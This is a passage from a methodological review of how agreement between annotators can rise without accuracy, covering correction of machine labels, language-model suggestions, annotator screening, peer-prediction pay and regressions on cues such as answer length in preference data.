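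Several newer methods drop the independence assumption, but each replaces it with another. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one approach that sorts annotators into groups that tend to err together and assumes that the groups are independent. If A to D form one group, their four votes count roughly as one. This is an improvement, but it leaves one vote against E's, with no way to tell which is right. If everyone learned the task from the same misleading instructions, all the annotators belong to a single group.

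Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, instead estimate several hidden factors that influence all judges, of which one is quality and others might be verbosity or style. Correlations between judges can reveal these factors but not which one is quality. By default, the method assumes it is the strongest, but if annotators rely mostly on length, the strongest factor is length. Zhao and colleagues recognize that the default can fail and suggest, as one alternative, using a small set of human-rated items to identify the quality factor. They tested CARE with panels of small language models on six classification and preference datasets, and one of its two versions was the most accurate method on five of them. Quality may well have been the strongest factor in those datasets. On the same six datasets, Dawid-Skene ranged from 10.5 points better than a majority vote to 15 points worse.

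Collecting more opinions does not solve the problem either. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) study a team that keeps asking new reviewers whether a label is right. Suppose reviewers approve a correct label 75% of the time, and a shared bias toward long answers makes them approve a certain kind of wrong label equally often. If 15 of 20 reviewers approve, a calculation that starts from even odds and assumes independent, unbiased reviewers puts the odds that the label is correct at 59,049 to 1. But the reviews can't distinguish a correct label from this kind of wrong one, because reviewers approve both at the same rate. JABER tracks both possibilities and can switch to a source of evidence that the bias affects less. However, the team has to specify in advance which biases are possible and how strongly they affect each source, which is what it was hoping to learn.

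### Asking the same person twice

Repeat labeling, which measures test-retest reliability, also needs no answer key. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, propose combining the result with agreement between annotators:

| | Low agreement between annotators | High agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| **High consistency within annotators** | Differing perspectives, subjective task | Straightforward task, good quality |
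| **Low consistency within annotators** | Ambiguous or difficult task, or poor quality | Systematic errors or changed values |

The comparison helps explain low agreement, since people who contradict one another but not themselves may hold different views. It does not help detect a shared cue. Someone who prefers long answers today will probably prefer them in two weeks, so a stable bias that everyone shares belongs in the top right cell, under good quality. In the shared-cue model, if an annotator's second attempt is a fresh draw with the same habits, self-agreement follows the same formula as agreement between two people, so it can also rise while accuracy falls.

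Abercrombie and colleagues also tried to validate the matrix. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 items from each of four datasets, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, and labeled them again two weeks later. The crowdworkers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and one another's 66.7% of the time. Two researchers then classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these classes did not explain where the items fell in the matrix. The researchers had trouble agreeing on the classes (kappa was between 0.02 and 0.47), so the test is weak evidence for or against the matrix.

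*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends using self-consistency to monitor preference annotators and determine their pay. The paper compares this with having an expert label a sample of each annotator's pairs. Experts and annotators can legitimately prefer different responses, so a mismatch is weak evidence of carelessness. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to be reasonably reliable. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to check a few hundred of them every week.

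Their alternative is to show some pairs twice. They assume that an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest, and that even a careful annotator guesses on a share δ of repeated pairs. Then

self-agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.02, a fully careful annotator repeats 99% of the labels and one who is careful on 80% of the pairs repeats about 89%, a difference that a moderate number of repeats can detect. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured self-agreement of 68% over three days, which would imply a δ of 0.64 if every participant had been fully careful. Repeats would be much less informative at that δ.

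The more serious limitation for detecting cues is that the formula treats careless answers as coin flips. An annotator who always picks the longer response spends no effort but has perfect self-agreement, so the formula classes that person as fully careful, and they would earn the full bonus for consistency. Such a bonus might encourage the habit, since a simple rule is easier to repeat than a judgment. An expert who judged correctness would match this annotator on only 60% of the pairs in the shared-cue example.

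### Paying annotators to match one another

Peer prediction schemes pay annotators according to how their reports compare with other people's. The simplest scheme pays for every match with a randomly chosen colleague. Everyone could then earn the maximum by always answering "left", so some schemes instead pay for observed matches minus expected matches, which is the numerator of kappa. If everyone answers "left", observed and expected matches are both 100%, and the payment is zero. If everyone judges carefully, nobody gains by becoming careless alone, which economists call an equilibrium.

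*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows why this is not enough. Its main example is students who grade one another's essays. A student can read the essay, which takes effort, or glance at its length, formatting and grammatical errors, which takes almost none. If all the others grade by length, a student earns the highest reward by doing the same.

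In the shared-cue example, annotators have a strong financial incentive to use the cue instead of judging the responses. At $1 a match, with left and right equally common, independent annotators who are right 75% of the time match on 62.5% of the pairs and earn 62.5 − 50 = 12.5 cents a pair. Annotators who all pick the longer response always match and earn 50 cents a pair. Perfectly accurate annotators would also earn 50 cents, but they would have to judge the responses. Annotators can all settle on the longer response without conspiring, because a cue that everyone notices is enough to coordinate them.

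Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every scheme that uses only the annotators' reports and needs no advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed. When careful judgment takes effort, there are always situations in which every annotator would be better off if all of them reported a low-effort signal. The scheme can reward a common signal but cannot identify which signal it is. Annotators will not necessarily find the low-effort one, however. Gao and colleagues cite experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction, and another in which they settled on uninformative answers.

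Occasional checks against trusted answers change the incentive because they reward annotators for being correct, regardless of how other annotators label the pair. Suppose judging a pair carefully takes effort that the annotator values at 3 cents, and the team pays $1 for matching a trusted answer on a random share of the pairs and a fixed amount on the rest. If careful annotators match the trusted answer 75% of the time and annotators who go by length match it 60% of the time, careful annotators earn an average of 15 cents more per checked pair. The extra pay covers their effort once the team checks at least 20% of the pairs.

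Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, adding peer payments on the unchecked pairs never reduces the number of checks needed for any of the general-purpose schemes they knew of. In this example, it greatly increases that number. An annotator who stops following length while the others continue matches them on only 55% of the pairs, and so earns 5 cents instead of 50 on each unchecked one. To make up for that loss, the team would have to check 80% of the pairs. The checks also have to come from people who do not use the cue themselves, or the checks will reward it too.

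### What the labels can identify

Disagreement among labels sets an upper limit on their accuracy, and if an item has one correct answer, an annotator who changes its label on a second attempt must have been wrong at least once. If annotators err independently and at least three of them label enough of the same items, the Dawid-Skene model can recover each one's accuracy. But as Ibrahim and colleagues explain, the model fits the labels equally well with the category names swapped, so the team has to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong.

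A team that suspects a particular cue can do somewhat better by adding information about the responses. If it records each choice as "longer" or "shorter" instead of left or right, a confusion matrix can represent a preference for length. In the shared-cue model, annotators' choices are then independent given the correct answer, so with enough data the Dawid-Skene method could estimate both their reliance on length and their accuracy. But real pairs differ in how much longer one response is. If annotators nearly always choose the longer response when the gap is large, the method may group the pairs by the size of the gap, and the team would mistake those groups for the correct answers.

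Known answers are more dependable, and a few can be enough to correct the model's errors. In the ten-pair example, if an expert supplies the answers to pairs 7 and 10, the team can hold these fixed and run the same procedure on all fifty labels. E's estimated accuracy then rises to nearly 100%, the estimates for A to D fall to between 50% and 70%, and the model gets all ten pairs right. Answers to pairs 1 and 3 would have changed nothing, because the longer response is also the correct one on those pairs.

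## Experiments that measured both agreement and correctness

A few known answers can correct a statistical model of the annotators, and can also test a protocol. A small number of research teams have changed one part of a protocol and measured the effect on agreement and on correctness, or on the closest available substitute for correctness. Most of these experiments concern grammar, topics or summaries, and the earliest dates from 1993. But teams that collect preference data make the same kinds of change when they show annotators a suggested label, screen them or train them for longer.

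### Correcting a machine's labels

The oldest of these experiments comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English labeled for grammar. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini, 1993) describes how the team chose between having annotators tag every word's part of speech by hand and having them correct the output of an automatic tagger. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts of 2,000 words by hand and then corrected the tagger's output on four others. The team counted errors against a benchmark version of the texts.

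| | Tagging by hand | Correcting the tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Errors against the benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Agreement rose from 92.8% to 95.9%. Without one text full of chemical and other formulas, for which the guidelines had no rule, it rose to 96.5%. Accuracy also rose. The team had measured it separately because, as Marcus and colleagues wrote, consistency "tells us nothing about the validity of the annotators' corrections".

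The design favored correction, however, so the true gain in accuracy may be smaller. Every annotator did the hand tagging first, so they had more practice when they began correcting. They had also trained for 15 hours on correcting and only six on tagging. And the team made its benchmark by converting and hand-correcting the tags of the Brown Corpus, an older collection from which the tagger had learned. If the tagger had learned a mistake from the Brown Corpus that the team overlooked, an annotator who accepted that mistake would have matched the benchmark.

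In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak, Huang and colleagues suspected that people who correct a machine's output are subject to anchoring, in which a value or label shown beforehand pulls a person's judgment toward it. Psychologists first demonstrated the effect with numerical estimates and later found a weaker form of it among experts. Berzak and colleagues tested for it in part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing. In dependency parsing, the annotator records the word that each word depends on, called its head, and the grammatical relation between the two. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked" as its subject.

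In the experiment, five students with months of annotation experience worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, the students received different jobs at random. One labeled it from scratch, and a second reviewed that person's labels. A third and a fourth each corrected the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG. These three didn't know whether the labels they were given came from a person or a machine. The fifth student ranked the three finished versions wherever they differed, without knowing which was which.

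The researchers then scored the two parsers against each set of labels. A parser's score is the share of words for which it gets both the head and the relation right.

| Labels treated as correct | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-based | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Turbo's score rose by almost seven points although Turbo itself had not changed. Each parser also did best on the labels that had started as its own output. Since one student corrected each parser's output under the same conditions, the starting point is the only good explanation for that pattern.

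The blind ranking measured how much anchoring reduced the quality of the labels. Where the human-based and parser-based versions gave a word different heads, the judges preferred the human-based one 64% of the time against Turbo and 61% against RBG. Each comparison covered about 440 such words out of 6,979. If the judges were right, the parser-based labels had the wrong head more often by roughly 1.8 points for Turbo and 1.4 for RBG. Turbo's score on heads rose by 4.6 points, so the labels' agreement with Turbo increased by much more than their quality fell. Many of the changed labels were apparently about as good as the ones they replaced. The judges preferred the human-based label only 52% to 58% of the time when both parsers had proposed the same alternative and a reviewer had approved it, compared with 74% to 85% when only one parser had proposed it. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest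 that annotators review the labels on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

Two people had worked on the human-based labels and only one on each parser-based version, which complicates the comparison of quality. The second person changed the head of 2.8% of the words. If every change was a correction, the human-based labels would have been 2.8 points less accurate without the second person's changes, and the parser-based labels would have been more accurate than them. The experiment is strong evidence of anchoring, but it does not show that one person correcting a parser does worse than one person starting from scratch. The judges had also trained alongside the annotators for months, so their preferences may partly reflect the group's habits.

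In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, a Czech team (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2022) divided four annotators into two balanced pairs. For each text, one pair corrected a parser's output and the other worked from scratch, and the pairs swapped roles on the next text. The people who set the guidelines then compared all four versions and resolved the differences, and the team treated the result as correct. On the 2,500 words that annotators labeled without any other aid, they got the head right 96.5% of the time under both protocols. They got both head and relation right 95.0% of the time with the parser and 94.5% without it, a difference well within sampling error. Kappa for the relations was 0.99 with the parser and 0.96 without it, and working from scratch took 1.7 times as long. The team concluded that starting from the parser's output makes the labels more consistent without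 making them worse, although with so few words the true accuracy on heads could still have fallen by about a point.

The three experiments disagree about quality, but they also differ in several ways that could explain it:

| | Marcus and colleagues | Berzak and colleagues | Mikulová and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's labels | Differed from benchmark on 9.6% of words | About 82% correct | About 91% correct in earlier tests |
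| People working on the human-only labels | One | Two | One |
| People correcting the machine's labels | One | One | One |
| Source of correct answers | Tags related to the tagger's training data | Blind ranking by a fellow annotator | Resolved differences among the four versions |
| Quality after correcting the machine | Higher | Lower | About the same |

The second reviewer probably explains much of the difference, since correction did worse only in the experiment that gave the human-only labels an extra check. Parser quality probably matters too. Measured against the human-based labels, the English parsers were wrong on about 18% of the words and the Czech parser on about 9%, so the Czech annotators had fewer mistakes to accept. The published results cannot separate the two explanations. The source of the correct answers is a smaller concern for the Czech result because two of the four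 annotators never saw the parser's output. If the other two accepted one of its mistakes, the difference would normally have come to light, and only a mistake that all four made would have counted as correct.

### Errors that correction removes and errors that it leaves

The Penn Treebank and Czech studies measured both disagreement and errors, which makes it possible to separate the mistakes annotators make alone from those they make together. The shared errors are the gap between the annotators' actual accuracy and the ceiling that disagreement puts on it:

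shared error rate = error rate − (disagreement rate / 2)

The formula slightly overstates shared errors if both annotators are sometimes wrong in different ways. The calculation below for the Czech study covers only the grammatical relations and derives disagreement from the published kappa.

| | Disagreement | Error rate | Errors made alone | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, by hand | 7.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
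| Penn Treebank, correcting | 4.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Czech relations, from scratch | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Czech relations, correcting | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

In both studies, correcting a machine's labels removed many of the errors that only one annotator made. It removed none of the shared errors, which seem to have increased in the Czech study. The Czech figures are rounded and come from a small sample, so the exact split between the two kinds of error is uncertain. Still, they show how a protocol can be harmless on average and yet make agreement misleading, since disagreement fell by about three quarters but the error rate fell by only about a quarter. If the Czech team had assumed that errors were independent, it would have estimated from the 1.0% disagreement that annotators were wrong on about 0.5% of the relations, a third of the actual rate.

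These results also show that the shared-cue model overestimates the harm of suggestions when annotators don't follow them blindly. The Penn Treebank tagger had an error rate of 9.6%, though some of this came from differences in convention rather than mistakes. The annotators had an error rate of 5.4% on their own and 4.0% when they corrected the tagger's output. Annotators who correct a machine can reject the mistakes they notice, and its correct suggestions prevent some of their own. Suggestions do harm mainly when their mistakes look plausible enough for annotators to accept.

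### Suggestions from language models

Some teams choose between annotation protocols by comparing agreement and speed. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts and agreed with each other 70–80% of the time. When the team hid the model's labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team showed the labels again for the next 160 texts. The time saved may well have justified showing them, but the slight difference in agreement was no evidence about whether the annotators' labels were better with or without the model's.

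Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a much larger, preregistered experiment on the effect of such suggestions, with 410 crowdworkers. In the main task, five people labeled each of 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. They could choose any of 20 themes that applied, such as "family & friends" as a reason for a health decision. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw themes that GPT-4 had picked, shown as text, as text that named AI as the source, or as labels already highlighted in the interface.

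The main measure was the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that annotators also chose:

overlap = suggested labels chosen by at least k of the five annotators / all suggested labels

The researchers calculated this for each quote and averaged the results.

| Annotators who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
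| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the different ways of showing the suggestions. The five annotators unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they couldn't see them and 38% when the interface highlighted them. This measure is narrower than ordinary agreement because it leaves out any label that annotators agreed on but GPT-4 had not suggested. It also does not mean that annotators agreed completely on 38% of the quotes.

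Schroeder and colleagues then tested GPT-4 as an annotator the way a team might, by treating the majority labels as correct and calculating GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. The average over the 20 themes was 0.47 with labels from unassisted annotators and 0.79 with labels from annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. For the open-weight model Llama 3.1, the averages were 0.44 and 0.79. As with the parsers, the models' labels were the same in both tests. A test set made with the protocol under test can therefore make that protocol, or a model that contributed to it, look better than it is.

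Neither result shows that the assisted labels were less accurate, because the experiment had no independent answer key. The unassisted majority is an imperfect standard, since someone who has to consider 20 themes for every quote will probably overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. For example, unassisted annotators gave the label "basing decisions on data" to four quotes, while those who saw suggestions as text gave it to 19. The first group may have missed 15 quotes, or the second may have accepted 15 bad suggestions. The experiment does show that annotators converged strongly on the suggestions and that this can change a study's findings. One theme went from being the rarest of the motives in its group to tying for second place.

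The closest thing to a test of correctness was a set of check questions on which nearly all of 15 earlier annotators had agreed. About 12% of the answers were wrong, with no significant difference between people who saw suggestions and people who didn't. This is some evidence that the suggestions did not stop annotators from reading the quotes. But the check questions were easy, and anchoring should matter most in doubtful cases. Annotators also reported more confidence when they had suggestions, so surveying them would also have favored the assisted protocol.

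Experts also followed suggestions, though crowdworkers may be easier to influence. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts labeled interview transcripts about AI policy in India, using a list of 20 topics. Each expert labeled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions, and each transcript went to one expert in each condition. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and it was higher with suggestions for every transcript and every expert. The model's precision, the share of its labels that the expert also gave, rose from 44% to 71%. Experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions.

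All of these figures compare an expert with the model. No two experts labeled the same transcript under the same conditions, so the study cannot show whether experts agreed more with one another, and it too lacked an independent key. An earlier stage gives some idea of what the experts may have missed by using the model's suggestions. The same experts first drew up the list of topics, two of them with GPT-4's suggestions and two without. The pair without suggestions listed 27 topics and the pair with them listed 12, most of which came from the model. After discussion, all four experts settled on a final list of 20. Five of those topics, including policing and surveillance, were missing from the model's list, and Choi and colleagues report that the experts insisted on keeping policing although it took up little of the interviews. With only two people in each pair, the difference in numbers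 could reflect the people rather than the suggestions. Either way, an agreement statistic calculated afterward would not reveal a missing topic, because it only measures agreement on the labels annotators were given.

If a team collecting preference labels shows annotators an AI judge's verdict before they choose, and agreement then rises, the team knows the verdict influenced them. To find out whether it improved their labels, the team needs answers from people who have not seen the verdict.

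### Selecting annotators who agree

A team can also raise agreement by changing who does the labeling. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) looked for reliable workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge machine-written summaries. They trained 200 experienced workers to rate a summary on six criteria, such as grammar and faithfulness to the original. The workers then rated three summaries, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. Only 26 workers passed an attention check and made at most one mistake, and 12 of those finished a longer task of ten documents with four summaries each.

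Eight of the 12 then completed the main test, in which they rated how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who had not been screened and 0.513 for eight workers from a commercial service that recruits vetted annotators. On the longer task, the best-matched pairs of screened workers had agreed more closely than any pair among three researchers who served as experts on the same task.

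To test correctness, Zhang and colleagues compared the workers' median ratings with those of experts on 50 of the questions. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. Because this interval includes fairly strong positive and negative correlations, the experiment did not establish whether the screened workers were accurate. The interval is also about as wide as one would expect from about ten independent ratings, whereas 50 would give an interval of about −0.25 to 0.31.

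Two other results make the low correlation harder to dismiss. GPT-4's ratings of the same questions correlated with the experts' at 0.83 (interval 0.41 to 0.96), so the experts' judgments were not just noise. The screened workers' ratings also correlated significantly with those of the workers from the commercial service, whose correlation with the experts was only 0.08. The two groups of workers, recruited separately, may therefore have shared an understanding of the task that differed from the experts'. The experts' alpha was 0.52, almost the same as the screened workers', so agreement within each group did not indicate which one to trust.

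The test also doesn't show whether the protocol change, screening workers, made the ratings more or less accurate. The published correlations with experts cover the screened workers, the commercial workers and a group chosen afterward with MACE, the statistical filter for careless annotators, but not the unscreened workers as a whole.

The screening had selected for correctness, since workers had to match the researchers' own ratings to pass. But they answered yes-or-no questions about three summaries, while the main test used a five-point scale and a different question. A qualification test shows that someone can do the task in the test, but the ability may not carry over to a different task. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a check of correctness to the later stage of the screening.

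### Instructions and training

Teams change the instructions and training in a protocol most readily, but there is less experimental evidence about them. The existing evidence mostly explains how they could produce agreement without accuracy. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) studied datasets for testing language understanding, many of which rely on crowdworkers, and traced biases in the workers' output to the instructions the datasets' creators wrote. Earlier research had mostly looked for the source of such biases in the annotators.

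This matters for agreement because everyone on a project reads the same instructions. Suppose a guide for preference labels has five examples, and the better response happens to be the longer one in all of them. Annotators may learn from the examples that longer is better, even if the text never mentions length. They would then agree more than before, and replacing them would not remove the bias as long as the examples stayed the same. A team can check for this with little work by writing a second set of examples in which the better response is sometimes shorter and giving each set to half of the annotators. If the two halves label the same pairs differently, the examples are influencing the labels.

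Training can have a similar effect through conversation. Bernts and Hak (1993) analyzed transcripts of a researcher talking with two coders who were learning to classify answers to open-ended survey questions. They found that the coders became more reliable partly because they learned practical rules that were independent of the written instructions, whereas the usual explanation is that coders come to understand the theory behind the categories. They warned that the apparent success of coder training may be an artifact of the training, and urged researchers to use stricter controls. Bernts and Hak returned to the question in *Coder training* (1996).

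Their evidence is five passages from the conversations of three people, so it shows how this can happen but not how often. An unwritten rule may be a good one, but agreement that depends on it is weaker evidence about the written protocol than the team thinks, since a new group with the same document may not reproduce the labels. The students in the parsing experiment, for instance, had met every week for months to settle difficult cases, and Berzak and colleagues acknowledge that this shared history raises agreement.

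Training two groups separately with the same instructions can test for such rules. If people agree much more within their own group than across groups, each group has probably developed its own rules. Agreement across groups does not show that the labels are correct, however, because both groups can make the same error, as the two sets of summary raters may have done.

Current advice still treats higher agreement as the goal. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of language models, recommends a workflow for experts such as clinicians and lawyers, whose labels are then used to check AI judges. The team screens its draft guidelines against a checklist before using the experts' time for calibration, in which they compare their interpretations. Screening should improve accuracy as well as agreement if it removes gaps that had led experts to read the same instruction differently,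 though *Thomson* notes that screening is only as good as the checklist. Calibration carries the risk that Bernts and Hak described. A team could measure the effect of calibration by having the experts label some items with known answers before and after it.

### Changes that raised both

Agreement and correctness often rise together, as they did in the Penn Treebank experiment and in the comparison of students' answers that Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger reported in 2025. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) is close to being a third example. Annotators in that study marked errors in translations and gave each translation a score. They agreed much more when an AI system had already highlighted the errors it had found. The researchers attribute the higher agreement on marked errors to the highlighting itself, but annotators also agreed more on the scores, which they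 gave without a suggestion.

The researchers had also deliberately damaged some translations and made the AI system leave the damage unhighlighted. Annotators passed 69% of these checks with the system's help and 65% without it. Relying on the highlighting should have made them miss more of these errors, so although the four-point difference may be chance, it gives no sign that the help made annotators less attentive. The checks did not test whether annotators would reject a highlight on a correct translation.

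Agreement and accuracy rose together most clearly in another part of the Czech experiment. For some texts, annotators also had automatic checks that warned them when a label broke a rule of the guidelines, and a separate human annotation of each sentence's meaning, which helped them work out its grammar. Among annotators who started from scratch, accuracy rose from 94.5% without these aids to 96.8% with both, and kappa for the relations rose from 0.96 to 0.99. Some of the improvement could be due to the texts, which were different from those labeled without aids, although the team had chosen them to be similar.

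The checks alone did not have this effect. Kappa for the relations rose slightly to 0.97, but accuracy was 93.9%, slightly lower than without any aid, though the drop is within sampling error. Mikulová and colleagues had expected a larger improvement and suggest that they had written too few rules. Warnings about broken rules can catch inconsistent labels but don't help the annotator interpret the sentence.

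The two aids also raised the accuracy of annotators who were correcting the parser's output, from 95.0% to 96.6%. Kappa for the relations was already near its maximum without the aids, at 0.99, and stayed there with them. A team that judged the aids by that figure alone would have concluded that they made no difference.

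## Measuring which cues annotators follow

The Czech annotators' agreement was already too high to reflect the improvement in their accuracy, and in other cases agreement and accuracy move in opposite directions. When a protocol change is meant to make annotators rely less on a superficial cue, a team can measure that reliance directly. It can test whether the cue is statistically related to its existing labels, or run an experiment in which it controls the cue.

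### Regressing labels on cues

The usual statistical tool is logistic regression, which relates the probability of a choice to several differences between the responses at once:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β₁ × length + β₂ × formatting + β₃ × tone + β₄ × quality

P is the probability that an annotator picks the left response, and each variable is the left response's value minus the right one's. The constant α accounts for any habit of choosing the left side. The quality measure should come from a separate source, such as fact-checkers who did not label preferences. The team fits the equation separately to the labels from the old and new protocols, ideally with the same pairs and with annotators randomly assigned to protocols.

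Suppose length is measured in hundreds of words and its coefficient is 0.5 under the old protocol. If the left response is 200 words longer and the two are otherwise equal, the log-odds of choosing the left response are 0.5 × 2 = 1, so annotators choose it 73% of the time. If the coefficient is 0.2 under the new protocol, they choose the longer response 60% of the time.

The team should check the quality coefficient before treating a smaller length coefficient as an improvement, because all the coefficients shrink when annotators choose more erratically. If the quality coefficient fell by the same proportion, say from 1.5 to 0.6, annotators still give length and quality the same relative weight and have only become more random.

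Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, uses a regression of this kind to adjust its rankings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the adjustment, which changed the order of the models. The regression includes differences in length, headers and lists, along with a score for each model in place of a quality measure. That score is the same for all of a model's answers, so it can't account for a long answer that is also better than the model's average. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later version that adds tone and emoji, the coefficient is 0.24 for length and 0.03 for headers. An answer one unit longer on the site's scale would win about 56% of the votes against an otherwise equal one.

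### When longer answers are also better

A length coefficient can be positive even if annotators ignore length. Suppose annotators choose the correct response 80% of the time regardless of length, and the longer response is correct in 70% of pairs. They will choose the longer response in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of pairs. If the team leaves correctness out of the regression, it gets a length coefficient of 0.49. This is confounding, because a third factor, correctness, is correlated with both the cue and the choice.

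Adding the true correctness of each response to the equation reduces the coefficient to zero, but real quality measures contain errors. If the team's measure identifies the correct response in only 80% of the pairs, and its errors are unrelated to length, the coefficient falls only to 0.37, which leaves three quarters of the false effect in place.

The opposite mistake can occur when the quality measure depends on the same cue. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* had crowdworkers mark specific errors in responses. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale, which the researchers considered good. Yet these workers missed more of the errors in assertive responses. They also marked a response as less factual when it answered a different prompt from the one shown, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the request. Apparently a poor overall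 impression affected their judgment of the details. A regression that used error marks like these as its quality measure would attribute part of the effect of a confident tone to quality.

### What regressions have found in preference data

Most analyses begin with a list of suspected cues. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead searched for cues automatically in seven preference datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data down into a few recognizable features, on the differences between paired responses. A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count constant.

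In the Chatbot Arena votes, responses with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text had a win rate 19 points higher, while refusals had a win rate 31 points lower. The refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, and the answers that beat them were often unsafe. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected had a win rate 14 points lower. Many preferences depended on the dataset; for example, flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF.

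A coefficient can easily mislead. In a dataset called Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The annotators were probably penalizing irrelevance, which the equation did not include. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, sustainability seemed to have little to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, partly because 75% of the annotators described themselves as center or left-leaning. The researchers also removed most questions with objectively correct answers, since correctness might dominate those labels, and they caution that their features may not cause the choices.

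*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing two protocols, because it analyzes a dataset in which experts and non-experts labeled the same 10,000 pairs of responses. An AI judge decided which response in each pair had more of a given trait. The score for that trait is the kappa between the judge's decisions and the human labels, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the responses differed on the trait, and a score of 0 means no relationship. For verbosity, the two sets of expert labels scored 0.30 and 0.32, and both sets of non-expert labels scored 0.37. If one response in every pair were more verbose, annotators with those scores would choose it 65%, 66% and 68.5% of the time.

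Both groups judged the same pairs, so a different mix of items cannot explain the gap. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules. The experts' scores were 6% to 16% closer to zero on all five traits on which annotators differed most, including formatting and formality. But more erratic choices by the experts would produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know whether the experts' labels were more closely related to a sound measure of quality.

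### Changing the cue and keeping the content

Researchers can avoid the confounding by running an experiment in which they choose which response gets the cue. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A language model first rewrote a response to add one cue, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effect of rewriting would appear in both. For each cue, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and the majority decided.

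For comparison, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from a public preference dataset. When only one response had a list structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, choice was much more strongly related to structure and less strongly related to jargon. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation with human choices was slightly negative, at −0.12. Annotators therefore did not favor every cue the researchers added, and the ordinary data poorly predicted how they would respond to a cue on its own.

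Some of the difference may come from the experiment itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that an isolated cue is easier to notice. Their instructions also asked participants to attend closely to both content and formatting, which may have raised the preference for lists. A team should therefore run the test with its own instructions.

In ordinary data, a response may have headings because a more capable model wrote it or because the question called for a detailed answer, and either could also make the response better. A regression can adjust for such differences only if someone measured them. In the experiment, the two versions differ because the researchers changed one of them, so if annotators prefer the version with headings, they prefer it because of the headings. To attribute a change in that preference to the protocol, the team must also randomly assign annotators to the old and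 new protocols and show both groups the same pairs.

All this depends on the rewrite changing nothing else, which is hard to achieve. One sample rewrite in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* lengthens a sentence about the benefits of exercise but also adds advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes daily. A reader could prefer the longer version because of that advice.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* had a larger problem of this kind. Its researchers used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers therefore excluded refusals and checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. By their count, the cautious answers had fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers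 thought the cautious answers had more. The check makes the result fairly convincing, though the researchers acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

A hundred pairs per cue is also rather few for comparing protocols. Suppose annotators choose the version with the cue 65% of the time under the old protocol and 55% under the new one. With one judgment per pair, a team would need about 370 pairs under each protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

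### Pairs in which the cue favors the worse answer

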